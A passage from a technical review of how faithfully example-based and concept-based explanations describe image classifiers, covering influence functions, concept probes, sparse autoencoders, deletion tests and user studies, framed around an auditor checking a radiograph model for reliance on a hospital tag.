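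The auditor's tagged radiographs are such a group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that the estimated influence of a group correlated strongly with its actual effect but consistently underestimated it. The paper leaves open whether this holds for neural networks. Adding up the effects of single removals can underestimate a group's effect. In the three-image example with two copies of image A, the single removals add up to about 0.25, but deleting both copies lowers the radiograph's score by about 1.3.

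### What the estimates describe

One of the two main replies to the charge of fragility is that the tests were at fault. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of a network's width or depth, though Basu and colleagues had reported a clear decline with both. They also object to rank correlation as a measure. In one comparison, two networks scored about 0.85, but the estimates were close to the actual changes for only one of them.

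They also object to continuing training from the existing weights. For a network trained on MNIST, the test loss rose sharply during this extra training. This suggests that the network had left the solution that the influence function describes.

However, Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlations fell steeply for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the flawed tests give no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. I think that is fair, but the same flaws mean the tests can't show that the estimates are accurate either, and an auditor of a large network needs to know whether they are.

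The other reply accepts the mismatch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question from the one people assume. They trace the mismatch with retraining to five sources, and find that three of them account for most of it:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a very different solution, while the influence function describes solutions near the existing weights.
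- The constant that researchers add to the Hessian to make it invertible acts as a penalty for moving away from those weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the network even if no image is missing.

The remaining two are errors in the calculation itself, from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹.

Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that they think influence functions estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts with the finished weights θ₀ and looks for new weights θ that minimise

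(1/n) Σᵢ D(new output for image i, old output for image i) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

D measures how much an output has changed, and L(z) is the loss on the training image z. The formula describes a network that does worse on z while its other outputs and its weights change as little as possible.

They removed randomly chosen images from the training sets of five MNIST networks and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three targets. The estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the new quantity, −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and −0.28 to 0.51 with the results of further training from the existing weights.

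The high correlations are less surprising than they seem, because the new quantity includes the same restrictions as the influence function. They show that the calculation is accurate, but whether it is useful depends on the auditor's question. Suppose a tagged training image has a high influence on her radiograph. Under this interpretation, making the finished network worse at that image would also change its prediction for the radiograph, even while its other outputs stay nearly fixed. This is evidence that the network treats the two images alike, which is relevant to how it decides, but not that it would have ignored the tag if that image had been missing from the training data.

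Because influence estimates matched retraining so poorly, many researchers had turned to an indirect test, giving some training images wrong labels and checking whether the method finds them. Bae and colleagues note that the results make it hard to tell which part of a method needs improvement. Passing the test also seems to be weak evidence of faithfulness. Wrongly labelled images tend to have high losses, so a method could find many of them by sorting the training set by loss, without explaining any prediction.

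### Random training and newer methods

Training on the same data with different initial weights or a different image order produces a different network. Removing a training image and retraining once therefore measures the image's effect plus an unknown amount of noise. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) argues that if this noise is large for a given training image and test image, it makes little sense to use any method to attribute the prediction on the test image to the training image.

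One response is to study many training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs across runs. For example, a training image might make the output for the auditor's radiograph much more variable without changing its average. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming a convex loss. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis, but it still has to work in practice on a given network.

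Averaging over runs takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test for GPT2-small, a small language model, with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. The researchers chose 50 sequences at random and removed each one separately, training the model with 50 random seeds each time. Including one run per seed on the full training set for comparison, the test took 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, so the missing sequence was the only intended difference. Testing every hand radiograph this way would take more than 600,000 runs.

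The linear datamodeling score is a more common test and takes less compute. Researchers train networks on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and check how well these totals predict the networks' outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that both the retrained networks and the attribution scores vary with random choices, which makes the test noisy. Researchers often reduce the noise in the attribution scores by averaging them over several runs of a method. Testing more inputs doesn't solve the problem, because all the inputs use the same retrained networks and so share much of their noise.

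*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, instead holds the random choices in training fixed. It predicts what one training run would have produced with different data, by calculating exactly how the final output depends on the weight of each training example at every step of the run. It reports predicting the effect of removing data almost perfectly, for image and language models. This is by far the best result on such a test among the methods discussed here.

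The drawback is that MAGIC requires a separate pass through the training run for every prediction it explains, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They propose variants that use less computation by estimating many influences from a small number of such passes, and report that these do better than existing methods. They also say that methods efficient enough for large networks often still predict the effect of removing data poorly. An outside auditor can't use MAGIC without the training data and the exact training procedure.

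Doing well on removal tests may not be enough either. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on language models, warns that agreement with noisy retraining results doesn't guarantee that a method will be better at finding the relevant training documents.

### Prototypes that don't look alike

A prototype network avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the input with stored image patches as part of calculating its prediction. But two patches with similar activation vectors may not look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) demonstrated this problem in ProtoPNet. Specially designed noise, and even JPEG compression artifacts, could change the matches so much that the explanations no longer made sense.

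The similarity formula is sensitive to small distances, so a change too small to see can turn a weak match into a strong one if it brings a patch's activation vector close to a prototype. An auditor could also mistake the reason for a match. If the hospital that tags its radiographs also compresses them more, a prototype network could match two wrists largely by their compression, and the auditor would attribute the match to the bones.

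One fix is to train the network on compressed and deliberately altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore these differences, but this only covers the kinds of alteration the designer thought of. In *This Looks Like That, Because...*, Nauta and colleagues (2020) instead change properties of an image, such as colour, texture and shape, and measure how much each change affects the similarity to a prototype. The network still makes the same comparisons, but the viewer learns which visible properties they depend on.

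### When a cited example is evidence

The auditor can learn about the network from a cited image only if the method would have cited different images for a different network. She can check this by running the tool on a copy of the network with random weights. If the same young, tagged hands still rank highest, their ranking may reflect only how similar the pictures are.

To support the claim that certain images contributed to the prediction, removing them has to change it by more than it varies between training runs. Suppose that ten networks trained on all the radiographs and ten trained without the tagged ones differ by 1.2 points in their average pre-puberty score. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13, so the effect is clear. A difference of 0.1 after removing a single image would be too small to distinguish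 from the variation between runs.

If an explanation claims that the network treats two images as similar, the auditor also needs to know which shared feature is responsible. She can paint over the tag in the training image and recompute the similarity, then do the same with a background patch of equal size instead. If the similarity falls much more when the tag is covered, the match depended on the tag.

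## Do the cited concepts reflect how the model decided?

Most concept-based methods need a probe dataset, and methods that discover concepts need settings and a random starting point. Changing any of these can change the explanation even when the network stays the same.

### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

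The baseline method, a weighted sum of concept labels, explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used the ADE20k dataset, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

They also used Network Dissection to name neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets (the appendix counts 69). Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron can respond to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts they were named after.

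The names were weak descriptions of the neurons. Network Dissection scores a name by the overlap between the neuron's active area and the labelled object, as a share of the total area they cover. For neuron 239, "pool table" scored 0.069 and "horse" scored 0.171, both above the method's threshold of 0.04.

For TCAV, the researchers compared concept directions from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images and trained one classifier per concept on each dataset. The classifiers worked well, on average ranking an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the mean cosine between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine about 0.04 away from zero, so the two directions for "pole" (0.059) or "bag"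 (0.006) were little or no more alike than random directions. The two for "ceiling" were more alike, at 0.267, but still far from the same.

This doesn't show that both directions are wrong. Suppose a ceiling adds 1 to the first entry of the activation vector and doesn't change the second. If the two entries otherwise vary independently, the best classifier has the direction (1, 0). If brighter pictures raise both entries together, a classifier does better by subtracting the second entry to cancel the brightness, and its direction comes close to (1, −1). The cosine between these directions is 0.71, although ceilings affect the activations the same way in both cases. With hundreds of entries, a classifier can make many more such corrections, and the cosine could fall much further.

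The difference between the average vectors with and without a ceiling would be (1, 0) in both datasets, as long as brightness is unrelated to ceilings. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) computes its concept directions this way because it is more robust than training a classifier. An auditor who prefers a classifier can split one probe dataset in half, train a classifier on each half and compare the two directions. If they already differ, the second dataset isn't the cause.

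Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the directions, not the TCAV scores computed from them. Two nearly perpendicular directions can easily give scores on opposite sides of 0.5, but this experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. To check this, they refitted the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The refitted versions agreed with the original on 63.7% of Pascal's test images and 75.7% of ADE20k's. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour a concept-based explanation from each dataset could explain.

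This advice has a drawback for the auditor with the tampered radiographs, because a probe dataset that resembles the training data would mix the tag with the bones in the same way.

### Names taken from top examples

Methods that discover concepts don't need labels, but they have a similar problem when a person names a direction from the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT often shared a simple pattern within one collection of text, but a different pattern in another. They found the same with directions that combine several neurons. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's activation vectors and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any one collection covers.

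The same thing could happen with radiographs. If the top images for a direction all show the MGH tag, the auditor would probably name the direction "tag". In images from another hospital, the top ones might show rings or the metal plate of a wrist splint, because the direction responds to bright shapes with sharp edges. The name would be accurate only for the first hospital's images. So before relying on a name, she should look at new images, including some that activate the direction only moderately.

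### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, one would expect toilets to be easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on activation vectors from a network trained on ImageNet. This network was different from the one they were explaining, but they report no significant difference with one trained on scenes.

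They measured success by average precision, which is high if the images with the concept rank at the top, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

These low figures are consistent with the good classifiers in the TCAV comparison, because the concepts there were relatively common and the two measures differ. For example, if 10 of 3,650 images contain a toilet, a classifier that detects 8 of them and wrongly flags only a tenth of the other images produces 364 false alarms. It ranks most toilet images above most others, but only about 2% of the images it flags contain a toilet.

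The explanations also cited the difficult concepts. The researchers examined the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each of ten random scenes in IBD, which splits the class weights into concept directions. In every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

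I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ramaswamy and colleagues draw, which is that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. A direction that detects screen doors poorly shouldn't be labelled "screen door", so an explanation that cites it is unreliable. But the network could still use hard concepts to recognise an easy class by combining several weak clues. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The comparison of how easily concepts and classes are learned is also uneven, since the network learned the scenes from a large training set, while some concepts had little more than ten positive examples.

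### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A concept can also be easy to predict but still misdescribe the decision. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept's value can carry information that doesn't belong to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a bottleneck for hand radiographs has a concept "young wrist" with a value between 0 and 1. Infants and pre-puberty children both have young wrists, but only the pre-puberty images carry tags. The network gives the value 0.95 to young wrists with a tag, 0.65 to young wrists without one, and 0.1 to older wrists. An auditor who counts anything above 0.5 as "yes" will find the concept correct for every image. But the next layer might calculate the pre-puberty score as ten times the value minus 8. The score would be 1.5 for a tagged pre-puberty hand and −1.5 for an infant's hand, so the tag would decide between the two classes even though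 the explanation cites only the wrist.

A sign of leakage is that correcting concept values makes the predictions worse. If a radiologist changes the infant's value from 0.65 to 1, because the wrist really is young, the score rises from −1.5 to 2 and the network wrongly predicts pre-puberty. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck for knee X-rays behaved somewhat like this when they gave concept accuracy too little weight.

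Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the class layer would remove the difference between 0.65 and 0.95, but leakage would still be possible. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and the network could use an anatomically odd one to signal a tag. It would then have to get some concepts wrong, which an auditor with labelled images could notice. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, argue that even models with a built-in concept layer therefore need independent checks.

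### Deleting and inserting concepts

Many researchers test concept-based explanations by editing the model's activation vectors. In a deletion test, they remove the concepts in order of supposed importance and measure how fast the output changes. In an insertion test, they start with no concepts and add them back in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

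Bhusal and colleagues give definitions for matrix factorisation with r concepts. They set the amounts of the k most important concepts to zero, rebuild the vector and let the rest of the network classify it. With Accuracyₖ for the share of images it then classifies correctly,

deletion score = (1/(r + 1)) Σₖ (Accuracy₀ − Accuracyₖ), for k from 1 to r

With four concepts, if accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the drops from the original accuracy add up to 3.5 and the score is 0.7. The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve as the concepts are added back. Higher is better for both scores.

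They compared FACE, their own method, with CRAFT and an earlier factorisation method called ICE, using 25 concepts for each. The table gives the results for one network design on everyday photographs (ImageNet and COCO) and celebrity portraits (CelebA).

| Method | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO | Deletion, CelebA | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Insertion, CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
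| ICE | 0.484 | 0.632 | 0.365 | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.604 | 0.932 | 0.861 | 0.953 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.635 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

With 25 concepts, the highest possible deletion score is 25/26, or about 0.96, so FACE comes close to it on the everyday photographs. Removing its top few concepts must have destroyed most of the network's accuracy, which is evidence that the output depends on those directions. Removing a concept that the network represents but doesn't use, such as left and right hands in the earlier example, would not cause such a drop.

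The comparison between methods is harder to interpret because the deletion score depends on Accuracy₀, the accuracy after the factorisation has rebuilt the vectors with all the concepts in place. For the "train" images, CRAFT's rebuilt vectors gave the right class only 40% of the time, so its deletion score for that class could not exceed 0.38, however well it ranked the concepts. FACE penalises changed predictions, which keeps its Accuracy₀ high. Part of FACE's lead may therefore come from more accurate reconstruction rather than a better choice of concepts.

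The deletion test also favours methods that put everything into one direction. Suppose a method returned a single concept for pre-puberty hands, pointing along the class weights themselves. Deleting that concept would remove the whole score at once, so the method would do very well, but the auditor would learn only that the network predicts pre-puberty when it detects pre-puberty. A combined direction for "young tagged hand" would also pass, even if she had named it "young bones", because the test shows whether the output depends on a direction, not what the direction stands for.

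### Activations that no image produces

Setting a concept's activation to zero can remove more than the concept's contribution. In the earlier example with three-number activation vectors, tagged radiographs had an average vector of (3, 1, 5) and untagged ones (3, 1, 1). The auditor's radiograph had (3, 1, 4) and a pre-puberty score of 4. A deletion test sets the last entry to 0, which lowers the score by 4. But untagged radiographs average 1 in that entry, perhaps because bones also have some bright edges. Setting the entry to 1 lowers the score by 3, which is a better estimate of what the tag adds.

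This error is small because the last layer is linear. Earlier layers feed into layers that have only received vectors from real images, so training did not determine how those layers respond to very different vectors. The output may change because the edited vector is unusual, whether or not the concept mattered. Insertion tests are more prone to this problem because they start with a vector of zeros. The concepts for a class also come from images of that class, so adding almost any of them to the zero vector may be enough to produce the right answer. This might be why all the insertion scores in the table are above 0.86.

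When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from a middle layer of one of their FaCT networks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. They take the collapse as a sign that their importance scores are faithful, and the network clearly does need these concepts. But concepts that contribute to every decision can't explain much about why the network classifies one image as a school bus and another as a volleyball. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, their scores still did better than the alternatives, which is more convincing evidence that the scores are faithful.

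Editing the image instead of the activations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elisha and colleagues measure a concept's importance by setting its region of the image to zero and calculating the relative fall in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the importance is 0.75. They also warn that filling an area with zeros or a plain colour creates artificial edges that contaminate the activations, and they avoid this when they compute concept directions. But these edges may still affect their importance score. The effect could be serious for a hospital tag, because a black rectangle in the corner of a radiograph looks rather like a tag.

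A better replacement is something the network could plausibly have received. The auditor could replace the tag's amount with the amount from a similar untagged radiograph, or fill in the tag with the surrounding background. As a control, she could make an equally large edit unrelated to tags.

### Sparse autoencoders against annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues compared the latents of sparse autoencoders with attributes that people had labelled in images of birds and everyday scenes. For each attribute, they looked for the latent that was active on most of the images with the attribute and few of the others. They also allowed combinations of up to three latents, in case the autoencoder had split the attribute across several.

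A good match may only be a correlation, so the researchers also tested the latents on their edited pairs of bird pictures, and on pairs of scenes in which an image generator had erased one kind of object. They removed failed edits by hand. They then checked whether the latents matched to the new attribute switched on and those matched to the old one switched off. The response score for birds would be 2 if this happened for every pair, and 0 if nothing changed.

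In a sanity check similar to the randomization test for example-based methods, they applied several measures of interpretability to trained autoencoders, an autoencoder with random weights and plain random numbers. Their own matching score was clearly lower for the last two, and the response score fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse. One, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, hardly distinguished the three cases. Another failed on the birds but not on the scenes. The third, which measures whether the autoencoder preserves similarities between images, was higher for the autoencoder with random weights than for the trained ones. An auditor could therefore learn little from a good score on any of these three about whether the latents are meaningful.

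Among dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, larger ones were not reliably better. For autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest latents, the match with bird attributes improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all designs and sizes, better matches went with better responses to edited images for birds. For scenes, there was almost no relation with combined latents and a negative one with single latents. The auditor therefore can't assume that the latent that best matches "tag" in her labelled images would respond if someone removed the tag.

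Every autoencoder also matched the attributes less well than a linear classifier trained on the labels, so the activation vectors held information that the latents didn't separate out. The test shows whether a latent follows an attribute, which is necessary for a truthful explanation. But the vectors came from general-purpose image models with no classifier attached, so there was no decision for the latents to explain.

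### Different runs, different concepts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the features depend on chance by training autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random initial weights. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the basic penalty on large latents were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

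Matrix factorisation has a similar weakness. For the class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues got a deletion score of 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with starting values calculated from the data. This is only one class, but the difference is larger than any between FACE and CRAFT in the table.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because one run may split "tag" into letters and a border while another keeps it whole. For the same reason, the absence of a tag feature from one run is poor evidence that the network ignores tags. An auditor can train several autoencoders and give more weight to features that recur. She should still test those features, because every run could merge the tag and young bones into one feature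 if the two always occur together.

### Faithfulness varies by concept

Even within one system, some concepts may be reliable and others not. Mollapour and colleagues examined a medical segmentation model and a general model that answers questions about images, both of which report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. They divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they covered and how much the system's response for that concept changed.

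The table shows the lowest and highest average correlations across four datasets.

| Concept | Segmentation model | Question-answering model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither system was consistently better. The question-answering model's reports on vessels followed the image much more closely than its reports on lesions, a difference that a single faithfulness score would hide.

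The differences may partly reflect anatomy. Vessels spread across the whole retina, so blacking out any region removes some of them. If the model just became less confident as more of the picture went black, its vessel score would look faithful. Lesions can be tiny, and seven large regions cover them only crudely. The study also used only 40 photographs, ten from each dataset. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the correlations show whether a reported concept depends on the right part of the image, but not whether a diagnosis would depend on the concept.

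An auditor can still apply the main result by testing concepts one at a time, because a good score for "wrist" gives no information about "hospital tag".

### Why the scores can't be compared

Deletion scores for concept-based methods can't be compared directly with retraining correlations for example-based methods. A deletion score measures how fast accuracy falls when someone edits activations in a trained network, while the correlation measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining on different data. The two measures also have different units and maximum values, so a deletion score of 0.89 does not show that a concept-based method is more faithful than an example-based method with a correlation of 0.4.

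A common test would need a question that both kinds of explanation can answer, such as how much the score would change if someone covered the tag. In the earlier example with three training images, the auditor's radiograph had the vector (2, 1) for shape and tag, and a score of 2. The tag's share of that score was 1, so the concept-based explanation predicts that the score would fall to 1. To get a prediction from the example-based explanation, she can recompute the similarities with the tag covered. The radiograph's vector becomes (2, 0), its dot products with A, B and C are 2, 4 and 2, and multiplying these by the alphas of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Both predictions are correct, and any errors would have been comparable because both explanations predict the same score.

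Explanations are shortened in practice, so the test would have to limit both kinds equally, for instance to five images or five concepts. It would also need a fixed rule for turning each explanation into a prediction, so that the result doesn't depend on what a person happens to notice in the images. A fair rule is difficult to write because only a concept list names the things to change. If the test included only changes to listed concepts, it would favour concept-based explanations. Planted faults, like those of Adebayo and colleagues, would help because the researchers know what the network relies on, even if it isn't a listed concept. The test would also need explanations of a randomly initialised network as a baseline, to show how much of the accuracy came from the images alone.

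Questions about training data would need a second comparison, in which researchers retrain the network without the tagged images and check the predictions from both kinds of explanation against the result. In the three-image example, removing A lowers the score by 1.17. The tag's share of 1 is closer to this than A's own share of 2 or the influence function's estimate of 0.23. This is an accident of a tiny example, but it shows that we can't assume example-based explanations would be more accurate, even on questions about examples. No published test seems to have compared the two kinds in this way on the same network.

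## Which kind helps people understand a model, and which do they prefer?

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfectly faithful explanation. Two studies from 2022 compared how well people understood a model when they were shown examples or concepts. In one, people who saw example images got about four in five answers right, while those who saw concepts did worse than guessing. In the other, the two groups did about equally well.

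### Finding out what a network relies on

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested whether people could work out which properties of an image a network uses. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that no participant would know anything about them beforehand. Each animal has four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs points inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. In some pictures these legs are in between, and those pictures are equally likely to show either animal, so leg position can't tell them apart.

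The researchers built two biases into the pictures. In the ambiguous pictures, they made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so colour gave a network extra information. They also gave most of the clear Peekies cube-like blocks and most of the clear Stretchies rounded ones, although a network could already classify these animals by their legs. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

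The researchers had generated the pictures themselves, so they could change one attribute at a time and see how the trained network reacted. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6% and bending the body 3.6%, but neither moved the score in a consistent direction. The right answer was therefore that the network used legs, colour and shape, and ignored background and posture.

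Each participant saw one of three displays, all with 50 images:

- The image grid showed random pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with "unsure" in the middle.
- The counterfactuals were rows of generated pictures that showed one animal gradually changing as the network's score rose.
- The concepts came from a matrix factorisation of the activations in a middle layer. Each concept appeared as a set of pictures with the matching regions highlighted, and had no name.

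The counterfactuals required a special network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a feature vector z and computes the score as w · z plus a constant. Adding αw to z raises the score by α times the squared length of w. With the class weights (0.5, −1, 1) from the radiograph example, the squared length is 2.25, so an α of 2 would raise the score by 4.5. Running the network backwards from the new vector produces a picture that shows what has changed. A counterfactual shows in pictures what a feature direction represents in the network, though it is neither a training example nor a concept.

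The main study had 240 participants. They watched three tutorial videos, had to pass a comprehension test after each, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written reasons showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

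| Display | People | Overall | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About 81% of the people who saw them called the background relevant, but only 46% said the same of the legs, which mattered most. Their written reasons show that many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture. But the highlights often covered the whole animal, so they could equally have indicated colour, shape or posture. This explains why people were confused, but not why their answers were nearly the reverse of the correct ones.

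The difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was too small to be statistically significant. The counterfactuals did help more people find the legs and the colour, but they misled some about the background, because it changed very slightly along each row. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. (The researchers had not planned these comparisons of single attributes in advance.)

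### What the grid and the concepts stood for

The result is weaker evidence against concept-based explanations than it looks. The researchers used the five concepts that correlated most with the network's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the strongest accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the score. Because of this, the researchers didn't tell participants which animal each concept favoured. They also expected the display to do badly, since highlighting a region can't separate two properties that occupy the same place. The study didn't test a list of named concepts, such as one with "leg position" at the top and a large number beside it.

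The image grid let people compare inputs with outputs, which Sixt and colleagues propose as the baseline that any explanation method should beat. It was not the kind of example-based explanation an auditor would get from a nearest-neighbour search or an influence function, because it didn't explain any particular prediction and its pictures were not the training images closest to a given input.

People using the grid can also reach a right answer for a poor reason. Of those who used it, 93% said that the network relied on block shape and only 59% said that it relied on colour, although it relied more on colour. Shape was easier to see because it correlated with leg position in most pictures. A network that used only the legs would have produced much the same columns, with cubes at one end and rounded blocks at the other, and people would probably have called shape relevant there too. An auditor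 who sorted her radiographs by pre-puberty score would have the same trouble telling whether the score depended on the tag or the bones.

How people reasoned also affected whether they noticed the colour bias. Some assumed that colour could be relevant only if all Peekies were one colour and all Stretchies another, so they dismissed colour after seeing a single blue Stretchy. Most of these people missed the bias. Others thought colour could make one class more likely, and they handled exceptions better. All-or-nothing reasoning is a concern for anyone who checks for spurious signals, because these signals rarely appear in every image of a class.

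### Predicting what a network will output

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave people a different task, choosing which of four classes a scene classifier had assigned to a photograph. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each person saw one kind of explanation, which used either 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, or ten example images the network had put in a given class.

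Participants who were given concept explanations had to tick the concepts they could see in the photograph. The interface then added up the coefficients of the ticked concepts and showed a score for each of the four classes. In an explanation like the one for the bedroom, someone who overlooks the bed lowers the bedroom score by 4.2, and another class may then have the highest score.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
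| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 25 | 64.8% | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 63.2% | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 63.6% | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |
| Ten example images | 25 | 60.0% | – | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so both kinds were of some use. The 4.8-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7.7 points with 25 people in each group. Accuracy varied widely among people, with a standard deviation of 23.9 points for eight concepts and 30.2 for examples. The difference in time is much clearer, since 32 concepts took four times as long as ten images.

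The two accuracy figures measure slightly different things. For examples, accuracy is the share of photographs for which people chose the right class. For concepts, people ticked the concepts they saw, the interface used those ticks to score each class, and accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right class scored highest. A participant who was good at spotting household objects could therefore do well with concepts without learning anything about the network.

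The choice of photographs also favoured the concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the network's predicted class. Someone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so every error with concepts came from misjudging the picture. In ordinary use, the weighted sum would sometimes disagree with the network even when all the ticks were right, so accuracy would probably be lower.

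As the list grew, people recognised a smaller share of the concepts, yet accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that each concept matters less in a longer list, so missing one has less effect. If so, people spent time on the extra concepts without learning more about the prediction.

### Showing people the nearest neighbours

Neither comparison showed people the neighbours of the image they were judging. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) did this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, with 149 people and a classifier that decides whether a picture is about baseball. Participants predicted how the classifier would label each picture. After a first block of 20 pictures, half the conditions also showed each picture's four nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the network's features, while the rest continued to show single pictures. No group saw explanations by concepts.

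In the last block, the group with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 labels correctly, and the group without them predicted 12.8. The neighbours helped mostly when they belonged to the class the classifier was about to choose. But the researchers had selected the pictures so that the classifier labelled exactly 14 of the 20 correctly in every block. Anyone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14, almost as many as the group with neighbours.

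Seeing the neighbours also made people's own answers less accurate. Participants judged for themselves whether each picture was about baseball, and those who saw no neighbours were right about 98% of the time throughout. In the other group, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. The neighbours were often of the opposite class, and they seem to have drawn people towards the classifier's answer. A radiologist who sees a row of young hands beside a doubtful radiograph might likewise judge its bones to be younger than she otherwise would.

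### Working with a concept bottleneck

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of people making decisions together with concept bottleneck models. Neither study had a condition with examples, so they show what concepts add but not whether examples would have added more.

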